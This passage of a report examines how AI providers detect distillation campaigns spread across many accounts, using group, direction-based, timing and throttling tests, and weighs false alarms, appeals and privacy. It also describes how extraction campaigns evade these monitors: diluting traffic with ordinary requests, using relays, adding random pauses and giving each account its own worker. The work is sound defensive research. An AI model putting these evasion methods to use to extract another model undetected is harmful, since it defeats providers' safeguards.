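Innocent users form groups too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a deadline, and a company may send one template from several accounts. A test that searches for the most unusual group each week will therefore always find one. To keep false alarms rare, the provider has to set its threshold above the score that the most distinctive innocent group usually reaches, so it can detect only campaigns that score above that threshold. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

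A single group of innocent accounts can hide an extraction campaign. In a simulation with 100 accounts that sent pictures to an image classifier, the main tests caught every campaign when users behaved independently, but none once a typical window contained one tight group of ten innocent accounts. On the tests' measure of concentration, the innocent groups scored 83 to 159 and the campaigns 26 to 30.

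A provider can measure the barrier before it has seen a campaign, because the barrier depends only on innocent traffic. Khilar did this for WildChat by measuring the strongest pattern that several accounts shared, then shuffling the requests among the accounts and measuring again. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the weeks used to develop the tests and 2.22 times as strong in later weeks, so a provider would have to keep measuring the barrier.

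### Searching for accounts that move together

Khilar's group test works as follows:

1. The provider converts each request to an embedding and combines an account's requests from one week into a summary of its topics.
2. It compares each summary with all traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a popular topic doesn't look unusual.
3. It searches for accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way, and selects the fewest accounts that make up half of the strongest shared pattern.
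4. It scores the selected group. The score is high if the requests concentrate on a broad topic without being near-copies of one another.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

The provider has to keep each past week's traffic intact, because shuffling accounts or requests to simulate normal traffic would break up the innocent groups of accounts and make the threshold too low.

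Khilar developed the test on WildChat, using scrambled IP addresses in place of accounts, and measured its performance on 24 weeks of traffic. In each trial, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each, as many as a typical innocent account.

Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns. The group test caught 93% of campaigns that sent generated maths questions and 62% of those that sent generated coding questions, with false alarms in 0.7% of innocent windows. The MMD test from Liu and colleagues caught 60% of the maths campaigns and 32% of the coding campaigns, even though it raised far more false alarms.

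The group test failed when campaigns resembled ordinary use, as the barrier predicts. It caught 1% of campaigns that used a broad set of generated instructions and 1% of campaigns that used random prompts from real users.

When the group test raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders, so a provider would still have to find the rest.

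Khilar had expected the test to work because distillation data lacks near-duplicates, but adding four rephrasings of each question reduced detection only from 88% to 80%. Campaigns with maths questions written by people were also easier to catch than those with generated ones. The score probably works mainly because it compares two properties of the same group, so changes in overall traffic largely cancel out and the threshold remains valid from week to week.

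### Campaigns diluted with ordinary text

When ordinary requests made up half of each colluder's traffic, the group test's detection rate fell from 85% to between 21% and 24%.

Khilar's remedy relies on dilution shrinking an account's difference from normal traffic without changing the direction of that difference. If each difference is drawn as an arrow, a colluder who asks only about maths might have an arrow of length 4, and an innocent chemistry student one of length 5. If half of the colluder's requests become ordinary, the maths arrow shrinks to 2, and a test that gives more weight to longer arrows will concentrate on the student. If the test first makes all the arrows the same length, 50 colluders' arrows will point in one direction and only the student's in another.

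The improved test does this, and it also ignores how strongly each account resembles itself, so one specialised user can't look like a group. A third version scores up to 20 groups each week instead of one. Khilar then finalised all three designs and ran them once on 17 later weeks of traffic, from May to September 2024. The table shows the percentage of campaigns each version detected.

| Campaign | Original test | Direction-based test | Up to 20 groups |
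|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| The same, half ordinary text | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Random prompts from real users | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The direction-based test was the only one of the three that still caught diluted campaigns. Its detection rate ranged from 50% to 57% when Khilar repeated the test with different simulated campaigns. The rate rose to 89% with another encoder and to 96% in larger windows that covered nearly all of a week's active accounts.

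The direction-based test was also harder to evade. When an attacker gave the most conspicuous requests to five of 50 accounts, an earlier version of the test flagged only those five, while the direction-based test flagged about half of the other 45.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because Khilar tested many windows from each week, and windows from the same week share users and events. In the development weeks, the direction-based test raised no false alarms in 960 windows. Because those windows came from only 24 weeks, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

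### Why the tests don't yet work on a large service

Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main test windows. On a service with 100,000 accounts, fifty colluders would make up 0.05% of them.

To study smaller shares, Khilar hid the same 50 colluders in larger populations, made by combining accounts from different weeks. The table gives the percentage of campaigns caught when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. Khilar set these thresholds with hindsight, from the same innocent windows used to judge the tests, which a provider couldn't do.

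| Accounts | Colluders' share | Original test | Up to 20 groups | Up to 20 groups, half ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42 | 100 | 83 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15 | 93 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0 | 100 | 17 |

The original test failed because it selected the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the colluding accounts, their score passed the threshold at every population size. Checking more groups mostly solved this for undiluted campaigns, but only with the hindsight thresholds. With thresholds that a provider could set, the best version had a false-alarm rate of 5% and caught 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns in populations of 5,000 to about 7,500.

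Khilar found no detector that was both accurate and usable when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer. Detection may be even harder on real services, because combining accounts from different weeks removes much of the coordination among innocent users, such as students who share a deadline.

Splitting a large population into small windows doesn't help either. When each window had only one colluder, every detector failed in all 352 trials because no window contained a group to find.

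The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the colluders, for example from payment records. Given 30% of them, Khilar added the 50 accounts whose requests differed from normal in the way most similar to the known colluders' requests, and recovered 96% to 100% of all colluders. This test also used hindsight and assumed the provider knew how many accounts were involved.

### What evasion cost the attacker

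A campaign that escapes detection may collect little of value. To measure this, Khilar trained a small student model on the answers to 3,000 requests from each kind of campaign and tested it on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The student solved 3.5% of the problems before training.

| Campaign | Caught each week by the direction-based test | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 100% | 10.4 points |
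| The same, half ordinary text | 50–57% | 7.6 points |
| Maths questions rewritten in users' style | about 0% | 4.4 points |
| Real users' prompts, half of them maths | 4% or less | 2.2 points |

Extraction campaigns that escaped every detector achieved at most 42% of the gain of the easily detected campaign. Attackers ran short of prompts that were both useful and convincing. When Khilar had a model rewrite 5,000 maths problems as ordinary users' messages, a classifier accepted only 395 as realistic.

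An ideal monitor would restrict the attacker far more. About 1.48% of ordinary WildChat requests were on this kind of maths. If $p$ is that share, $n$ the number of requests and $\alpha$ the permitted false-alarm rate, the number of extra maths requests that an attacker can hide is about

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the ideal monitor could detect about 51 requests beyond the 291 that ordinary users would send over twelve weeks of 1,640 requests. The campaign built from real users' prompts sent about 820 maths requests a week and still escaped detection, because a real monitor, unlike the ideal one, has no list of which accounts to watch.

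The 42% figure comes from a very narrow test. Khilar used one student model with 360 million parameters, one benchmark and two training runs. The student was tested on 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. The training answers came from existing datasets and chat logs instead of a model under attack.

Evasion does not always reduce how much the student model learns. A second student, which already had some mathematical skill, learned just as much when half of the requests were ordinary text. The model that rewrote the problems had only 1.5 billion parameters. A leading model would probably imitate users much better, which would give the attacker more prompts that are both useful and hard to detect.

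### Relays

A relay has a steady supply of realistic prompts because its customers write them. If requests from a relay's accounts have the same distribution as those from ordinary accounts, no test of the requests can tell the two kinds of account apart. Testing the responses wouldn't help either, since the same model would answer both in the same way.

Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An account that serves many customers could cover an unusually wide range of subjects, or jump between subjects mid-session.

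Khilar's results contain a hint of this. Some simulated accounts contained random prompts from many real users, which made them less focused than any real person's account. The direction-based test ranked windows with these accounts above ordinary ones 88% of the time, although it caught none of them at its normal threshold. Khilar did not simulate a relay and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment. The accounts in Moonshot's alleged relay averaged only about six requests a day, which would leave little data for judging how varied each account's requests were.

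### Finding the rest of a campaign from its timing

Accounts that send requests on different subjects may still be using the same software. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) looks for traces of the dispatcher, the part of the attacker's software that decides which account sends the next request. The method uses only the time each request arrived and the time its response finished.

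Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. A worker here is a program that sends a request, waits for the response and then sends another. At most eight accounts can be busy at once, so when one goes quiet, another soon becomes active. To measure this turn-taking, let $X_i$ be the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress and $N$ the total for all the accounts:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

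If the accounts are independent, $R$ is 1. If workers are busy a fraction $p$ of the time and choose among $M$ accounts at random, $R$ is $(1-p)/(1-p/M)$. With eight workers busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, $R$ is about 0.2, so the total varies about a fifth as much as it would for independent users.

Timing mainly helps a provider extend a list of known accounts. The provider ranks every other account by whether it tends to be busy when the known ones are idle, start just after they finish, or be busy at the same time. To choose among these signals, the provider hides each known account in turn and checks which signal best finds the hidden account.

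Khilar tested this on 742 simulated accounts that used a small live model, and on three hours of real traffic from the serving records that Nixon and colleagues released. The real traffic had no known campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four common kinds of dispatcher.

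At an AUC of 0.95, about 150 of 3,000 unrelated accounts would on average rank above a given campaign account, and about 50,000 of a million would. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, the provider selected as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and 72% of those selected belonged to the campaign. A provider should therefore use the ranking to decide which accounts to examine next.

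Results were worse for other dispatchers. When the software kept using one account until the provider refused a request or a time limit passed, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.81. For agents that used one account for a whole task, the ranking was no better than guessing. Timing also can't link accounts if each has its own worker, because they then look exactly like independent customers. That arrangement barely slowed the attacker when usage limits were loose. When limits were tight and the attacker could run only a few workers, the best way of evading detection ran at 55% to 61% of normal speed.

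The method needs a reliable set of starting accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and puts its system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts flagged with that accuracy could form the starting set. A drift alert on a stolen account might also help, but Khilar tried no starting set smaller than 10% of a campaign. The AUC also fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the starting accounts were wrong.

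Searching without any known accounts was less successful and did not find the planted campaign among all the accounts in any of the three hours of real traffic. It did find 46 real accounts that each completed 183 to 191 requests in one hour, almost all to the same model. These counts were closer together than they would probably have been if software had assigned the requests at random, in which case they would typically have differed from their average by about 14. A later search, which Khilar designed after seeing the first results, found a similar group of 56.

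Khilar's software classified both groups as relays that used their accounts in rotation, but Khilar does not claim that either was abusive. Sharing accounts this way may be legitimate on that service. In the live test, the easiest accounts to link (AUC 1.00) belonged to a simulated company that spread its own work over ten keys. Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what the software is for.

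### Testing whether work moves between accounts

A provider can also change something at random and see how other accounts react. This has a statistical advantage over the tests described so far, because the provider knows exactly how it made its random choices and doesn't need a clean history of normal traffic.

Khilar's request study simulated this with throttling, a limit on how fast accounts can send requests. The provider picks a suspicious group of accounts and decides at random, for each of twelve weeks, whether to throttle it. It then checks whether other accounts with similar requests become busier in the throttled weeks or the week after. There are 4,094 possible schedules if at least one week is throttled and at least one is not. The p-value is the share of these schedules that would have made the link look at least as strong as the actual schedule did.

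When nothing connected the accounts, the test gave one false alarm in 120 runs at the 1% level. It detected every campaign that moved throttled work to accounts outside the flagged group. Campaigns that dropped the work instead lost 40% of their output. In the largest population, however, the flagged group already contained all 50 colluders, so no others were left to take on the work.

Innocent teams can react in the same way, because many companies set up their software to switch accounts when one stops working (failover). A simulated team of 20 accounts with failover set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Throttling would also slow down any honest users in the flagged group, about 16 to 42 accounts per detected campaign by Khilar's estimate. Twelve weeks may also be long enough for an attacker to finish.

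Khilar's timing study tested a faster and gentler version. The provider delays the end of randomly chosen responses by 150 milliseconds, then checks whether the next request on another account arrives correspondingly late. In 40-minute tests, this linked accounts whenever the software sent each request through a different account without pausing in between. Random pauses of up to two seconds hid the link. The simulated company also triggered this test.

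### Reducing what many accounts can collect

A provider can also make extra accounts less useful without finding out who controls them. A language model uses random numbers to help choose its words. Diao and colleagues propose setting these numbers according to the subject of a request and how many requests the account has already made on that subject. One account's responses remain as varied as before. But if 50 accounts each make their third request about the same kind of maths problem, the model uses the same random numbers for all 50, so the answers are less varied than 50 independent ones.

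In theory, if $K$ accounts each send $T$ requests, the sampling error normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With the shared random numbers, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of subject groups the campaign covers. Extra accounts therefore help much less when a campaign covers few subjects. Grouping requests that are only roughly alike adds a separate error.

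Diao and colleagues trained student models on answers from a large Qwen model. One student's GSM8K score rose from 43.6% to 73.4% after training on ordinary answers, but only to 62.7% after training on answers produced by their method. Across five combinations of student and test, the method cut the gain by 19% to 44%.

The training data contained ten versions of every question, which probably favoured the method. An attacker who asked each question once would have fewer duplicated answers to lose. Campaigns on many subjects, including relays, would also be less affected. Honest researchers who spread an evaluation over many accounts would receive less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access.

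Anthropic has focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, which it says distillers value most. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on how reasoning data moves between accounts and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic estimates that distillers now obtain 90% to 99% less reasoning. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so a relay that looked like ordinary use could be missing from that estimate.

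## From an alert to a decision about the account

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which misuse the model, and a detector flags 90 of those. The table shows how many innocent accounts it also flags.

| False-positive rate | Misusing accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
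| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Even an alert from the best of these detectors is slightly more likely to concern an innocent user than a guilty one. A real drift detector would probably do worse than its nominal rate, because some innocent users change how they use the model for honest reasons, such as starting a new job.

### Adding a second signal

If a share $m$ of accounts misuse the model, and a detector has a detection rate $D$ and a false-positive rate $\alpha$, the odds that a flagged account is guilty are

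$$\frac{m}{1-m}\times\frac{D}{\alpha}$$

A second signal multiplies these odds again, as long as it is independent of the first. Suppose half of misusing accounts, but only one innocent account in 200, share a payment card with an account that the provider has already banned. A shared card then multiplies the odds of misuse by 100. Of the 90 misusing and 1,000 innocent accounts that the 0.1% detector flags, 45 and 5 have such a card, so 90% of the remaining alerts are correct. However, a provider that requires both signals acts on only 45 of the 100 misusing accounts.

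The gain is much smaller if the signals are related. For example, resellers' honest customers might receive unusually varied responses and also share cards. If 10% of the innocent accounts with an alert have a suspicious card, instead of 0.5%, then 100 innocent accounts remain alongside the 45 guilty ones, and only 31% of the accounts flagged by both signals are guilty. Two measurements of the same responses, such as length and topic, are even less likely to be independent, because a new project can change both.

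The share of misusing accounts matters just as much, and it may differ greatly between kinds of misuse. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says the proxy networks behind extraction control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. If 1% of a provider's accounts took part in extraction, about 90% of the 0.1% detector's alerts would be correct, even without a second signal. For rarer misuse, such as work on a biological weapon, almost all of its alerts would be false.

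Khilar makes a similar calculation for groups of accounts that appear to share software. If honest groups are ten times as common as campaigns, 9% of the groups from a blind search are campaigns, and if they are a hundred times as common, 1% are. In real serving records, Khilar found about one group of accounts per hour taking turns among every few thousand active accounts. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to decide what to investigate, not to punish accounts automatically.

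### What each response should require

A provider does not have to choose between ignoring an alert and closing the account. Suppose an action would do harm $L$ to an innocent user and prevent harm $B$ if the user is guilty. If $p$ is the probability of guilt, the action is worthwhile when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)L$, or

$$p>\frac{L}{L+B}$$

The table applies this rule to increasingly serious steps. The ratios are invented, and a provider would have to choose its own.

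| Step | $L:B$ | Probability needed | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | 1:200 | 0.5% | One alert |
| Check payment and network records | 1:50 | 2% | A change that persists in new responses |
| Human review | 1:20 | 5% | No model update or seasonal change that explains it |
| Identity check | 1:4 | 20% | A reviewer's concern, or a link to banned accounts |
| Limits on use | 1:1 | 50% | Two independent kinds of evidence |
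| Suspension | 19:1 | 95% | Specific conduct that breaks a rule |

By this standard, an alert from the 0.1% detector would justify a human review and one from the 0.01% detector would justify an identity check, but neither would justify suspending anyone.

The value of $B$ is debatable, particularly for extraction. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before imposing new restrictions. If it adds little, a provider needs stronger evidence before it inconveniences a suspected distiller. When the possible harm is very large, a provider can block a dangerous response at once and decide about the account later. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators looked further because the work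 was also meant to take place at a military research institute.

Collecting more data takes little effort and removes alarms that arose by chance, but not those with an innocent cause such as a new job, which the user will still have next week. The provider could also have a model read some of the text. Reading 50 conversations from each of the 1,090 accounts flagged by the 0.1% detector would cost about $16 at the price in Mishra and colleagues' test, $0.0003 a conversation. Longer conversations would cost more.

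Payment and network records can connect an account to others the provider already knows, but a connection to a suspicious organisation doesn't show what the user is doing. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

A high false-positive rate adds many hours of human review. If each review takes 15 minutes, the 1% detector's alerts take about 2,500 hours to review and the 0.1% detector's about 270. Reviewers also need to see more than a few exchanges. Anthropic found a company using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, with about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange showed that the customers believed they were talking to real people.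 A reviewer would have needed to know how the company advertised the apps.

An identity check works well only after the provider has used other evidence to rule out most innocent accounts. Suppose 80% of guilty users fail or refuse the check, as do 10% of innocent users, perhaps because they lack the right document or don't want to share it. If the provider checked everyone the 0.1% detector flagged and banned those who failed or refused, it would ban 72 guilty accounts and 100 innocent ones. If it checked only those who also had a suspicious card, it would ban 36 guilty accounts and, on average, half an innocent one. Passing the check is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems, because the proxy services use false identities.

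If the provider suspects that a key was stolen, it should first ask the owner whether they recognise the new activity, using contact details that predate the change. Answering takes an innocent owner a few minutes, and a theft victim can replace the key and keep the account. If the thief is spending thousands of dollars an hour, it makes sense to limit the key temporarily before the owner replies. Asking is less suitable when the evidence points to the owner, because it would warn an owner who was misusing the account.

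A clear breach of a rule is better grounds for suspending an account than a guess about intent. Anthropic says it cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work with both peaceful and harmful uses. It banned users who were redesigning toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, because they were in regions where it does not offer Claude. It therefore did not have to decide whether the research was meant for medicine or weapons. If the users had been in a permitted country, it would have faced that harder question.

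Suspension may also prevent less harm than a provider hopes. The operator of the platform used to send the chikungunya request regained access within days of Anthropic's ban, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Honest users are less likely to return under a false name, so a ban may keep them out for longer than it keeps out people who misuse the model.

The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Refusals on the platform's Claude accounts could then fall because the worst requests no longer reached Claude. A provider that saw only its own records might think its warning or limit had worked.

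### What providers say they do

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar sequence. The company finds suspicious activity through its own tools, its enforcement team, partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic bans the accounts involved.

For extraction, Anthropic tries to attribute activity to an organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. In one case it also checked a campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap, which is useful evidence because it comes from outside Anthropic's logs. Attribution lets a provider act against a whole campaign at once, but a wrong attribution could affect every account the provider has linked to that organisation.

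Anthropic's September report says the company's systems can demand proof of identity when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail this check. The report does not say how strong the signs must be or how many honest users fail.

Khilar quotes Anthropic's October 2026 post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, as saying that the company bans distillers' accounts "often in less than two hours", while CNN Chile's Spanish version says "sometimes". At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, an average account would have received about 70 responses in two hours. In the refusal example, detecting a rise from 2% to 5% took 424 responses, so bans this fast probably depend mainly on the content of requests or on account records, not on gradual drift.

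News reports and researchers disagree about what the post's false-positive rate of below 0.1% measures. The Straits Times attributes it to the safety system, and Khilar presents it as the error rate of the classifiers that ban accounts. CNN Chile describes it as the share of cases in which the filters block legitimate requests.

If a filter wrongly blocked each legitimate request with an independent probability of 0.1%, an honest account that sent 1,500 requests a month would have a 78% chance of having at least one blocked. In practice, the errors probably cluster among a few users whose work resembles extraction. A blocked request is also much less serious than a ban, and The Tribune reports that Anthropic uses bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests only against persistent abusers. So if 0.1% is the error rate for requests, no one can use it in the table of a million accounts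 to calculate how many bans are wrong.

OpenAI has described the same problem but given less detail about its response. In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, it accused DeepSeek of developing "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's detection systems, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google says its systems recognised a campaign against Gemini in real time. Khilar points out that the providers' detection methods are not public, so outsiders cannot check how often those methods flag honest users or whether they use drift.

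### The US government's advice

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA released a joint advisory, AA26-251A, about extraction by Chinese AI companies. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) notes that the advisory's recommendations are mainly for model providers.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the signals that the agencies recommend watching:

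- how much an account uses compared with what its subscription costs
- new accounts that reach maximum use immediately instead of building up to it
- similar timing and behaviour across groups of accounts

The second signal measures how far an account deviates from other new accounts, so it can work where drift cannot. But it would also flag an honest company that moved a finished product from another provider and started sending all its traffic on the first day.

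The most controversial recommendation is to give suspected distillers worse or different answers without telling them. A provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, or reach the correct answer by another route. The agencies argue that a distiller who knew about the change would find a way round it, but they say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

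But a provider has to recognise an evaluator before it can make that exception, and an evaluation can look exactly like extraction. If a provider applied the policy to every account that the 0.1% detector flagged, it would secretly alter the answers of about 11 honest users for every guilty one. The honest users could not appeal, because they would not know about the decision. SecureWorld adds that the published advice gives honest heavy users a reason to wonder whether their own answers have been altered.

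Secret changes would also interfere with drift monitoring. Shorter reasoning changes the account's response distribution even if the user's requests stay the same, so the provider might mistake the effect of its own action for further evidence of misuse. To prevent this, the provider would have to record the intervention as a change in the model and leave the altered responses out of the account's baseline. A visible limit avoids some of these problems, and an innocent user can challenge it.

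The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and API resellers to share information. Sharing could reveal a campaign that splits its traffic among several companies. SecureWorld notes, however, that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. Sharing could also spread one company's mistake to others. If two providers flag an account because both used the same list of suspicious IP addresses, a third should not count their alerts as independent.

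### When the flagged user may be innocent

A recent dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a flag. The Russian-language article *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) reports that Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used an open model to generate training examples. Shao says Claude only sent out the jobs and analysed the results. Anthropic's systems then allegedly ended sessions, moved Shao from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 and blocked work on two common training methods.

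If Shao's description is accurate, the training examples came from another model, not Claude. Claude's responses could still have resembled those in Zhipu's alleged campaign, in which Claude judged other models' work. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared, so no one outside the company can say what caused the restrictions. According to the headline, Anthropic has begun blocking paying users on a large scale, but the article's only evidence is one user's story.

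A detector with a low overall false-positive rate can still have a high one for a small group. Suppose 2% of innocent accounts belong to people with unusual work, such as security researchers and model evaluators, and the detector flags 4% of those accounts and 0.02% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.1%. Among a million innocent accounts, that is about 1,000 false alarms, 800 of them for people in the small group.

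Comparing an account with its own past helps people whose work is always unusual, but it is less fair to people whose work often changes, such as freelancers, students and people between jobs. The supporting evidence can be unfair too. One researcher who used Claude to plan work on dangerous bird flu viruses had an anonymous email address and connected through rented servers in the US. A journalist hiding from a hostile government might also use both. A provider should therefore measure error rates separately for different kinds of work, languages and countries before treating such signs as evidence.

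An appeal can correct some mistakes if the provider gives a reason specific enough for the user to answer. If the provider says "your account received 40,000 answers to mathematics questions in three days", an evaluator can produce the test and explain what happened to the answers, but "your account showed unusual activity" is too vague. The provider may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but someone who did not make the original decision can still review them. After a successful appeal, the provider should add the new work to the account's baseline, because the same work could otherwise trigger another alert.

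Appeals give only a rough measure of wrongful suspensions. If a provider suspends 1,000 accounts, receives 200 appeals and restores 50 accounts, it has counted 50 mistakes, or 5%. The true number could be higher because some innocent users give up, or lower because some guilty users win their appeals. Reviewing a random sample of all suspensions, including those without an appeal, would give a better estimate.

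### Keeping records of what people ask

To monitor drift, a provider needs to keep records for a long time, especially for light users. If it deletes them after 30 days, it has only 150 responses for someone who receives five a day, and at a 2% refusal rate about three of those are refusals.

The provider can keep weekly counts for each category of response and delete the text. The counts reveal much less than full conversations, but a record of how often someone asked about depression, debt or immigration is still sensitive. Deleting the text also makes alerts harder to review. A reviewer can see that code for breaking into websites rose from zero to 4.8% of responses, but not whether the classifier was wrong or the user was testing their own site.

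Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or responses. These agreements protect trade secrets and patients' records but can also hide misuse. Anthropic says the platform behind the chikungunya request used such a service to conceal content, and that the platform's customers still reached Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. Anthropic concludes that providing advanced biological abilities safely requires some retained data and checks on users' institutions. The customer could instead keep the records and investigate alerts itself, which would be less intrusive but works only if the provider has good reason to trust the customer.

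An investigation can also expose people who have never dealt with the provider. The sessions that Chinese companies allegedly passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of their own users. Anthropic's investigators learned that one person was asking for an analysis of surveillance footage in the belief that Kimi was answering. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* mentions an X user's related objection that the February accusations showed how easily Anthropic could identify its users. Those accusations named companies, but the IP addresses and metadata behind them could also help identify individuals.

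The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A freelancer who loses a tool they need for work would have a stronger case that the effect is significant than someone who loses access to a chatbot for a day. Human review would provide little protection if the reviewer approved every automatic ban without examining it.

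### Reducing misuse without judging each user

Some defences apply the same rule to everyone and don't need a user's history. Anthropic has stopped API customers on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from editing the part of a conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, because distillers use such edits to extract that reasoning. On several slightly older models, the rule applies only to new API accounts. Claude also summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

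Under these rules, no one has to decide whether a particular customer is a distiller, so no one is falsely accused. But the rules restrict every customer. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses, and CNN Chile reports that some developers had to update their software. The rules also don't stop someone from using a stolen key for ordinary coding.

A provider can also estimate misuse across the whole service. Khilar cites a method by Herley that bounds the share of mixed traffic that is abusive without labelling any of it. This would help with the base-rate problem, because the provider could estimate how common misuse is before deciding how much to trust an alert, though the estimate would not identify which accounts are abusive.

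Strong privacy guarantees make that limit exact. Differential privacy is a mathematical promise that changing one person's data can alter the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. If a published list of alerts kept that promise for each account, its detection rate $D$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$ would have to satisfy

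$$D\le e^\varepsilon\alpha$$

Under user-level differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the provider could detect at most 0.27% of misusing accounts. This guarantee is suitable for statistics about all users, but it prevents a system from reliably singling out one of them.

The case for monitoring individual accounts is strongest when the account's owner wants it. A company could ask the provider to keep weekly counts for its API keys and send any alerts to its own security staff. They would know whether the company had started a new project, and they could replace a stolen key without an identity check or a suspension. The provider could delete the counts whenever the company asked. An operator who opened an account for extraction would have no reason to sign up for this monitoring, or could ignore the alerts.
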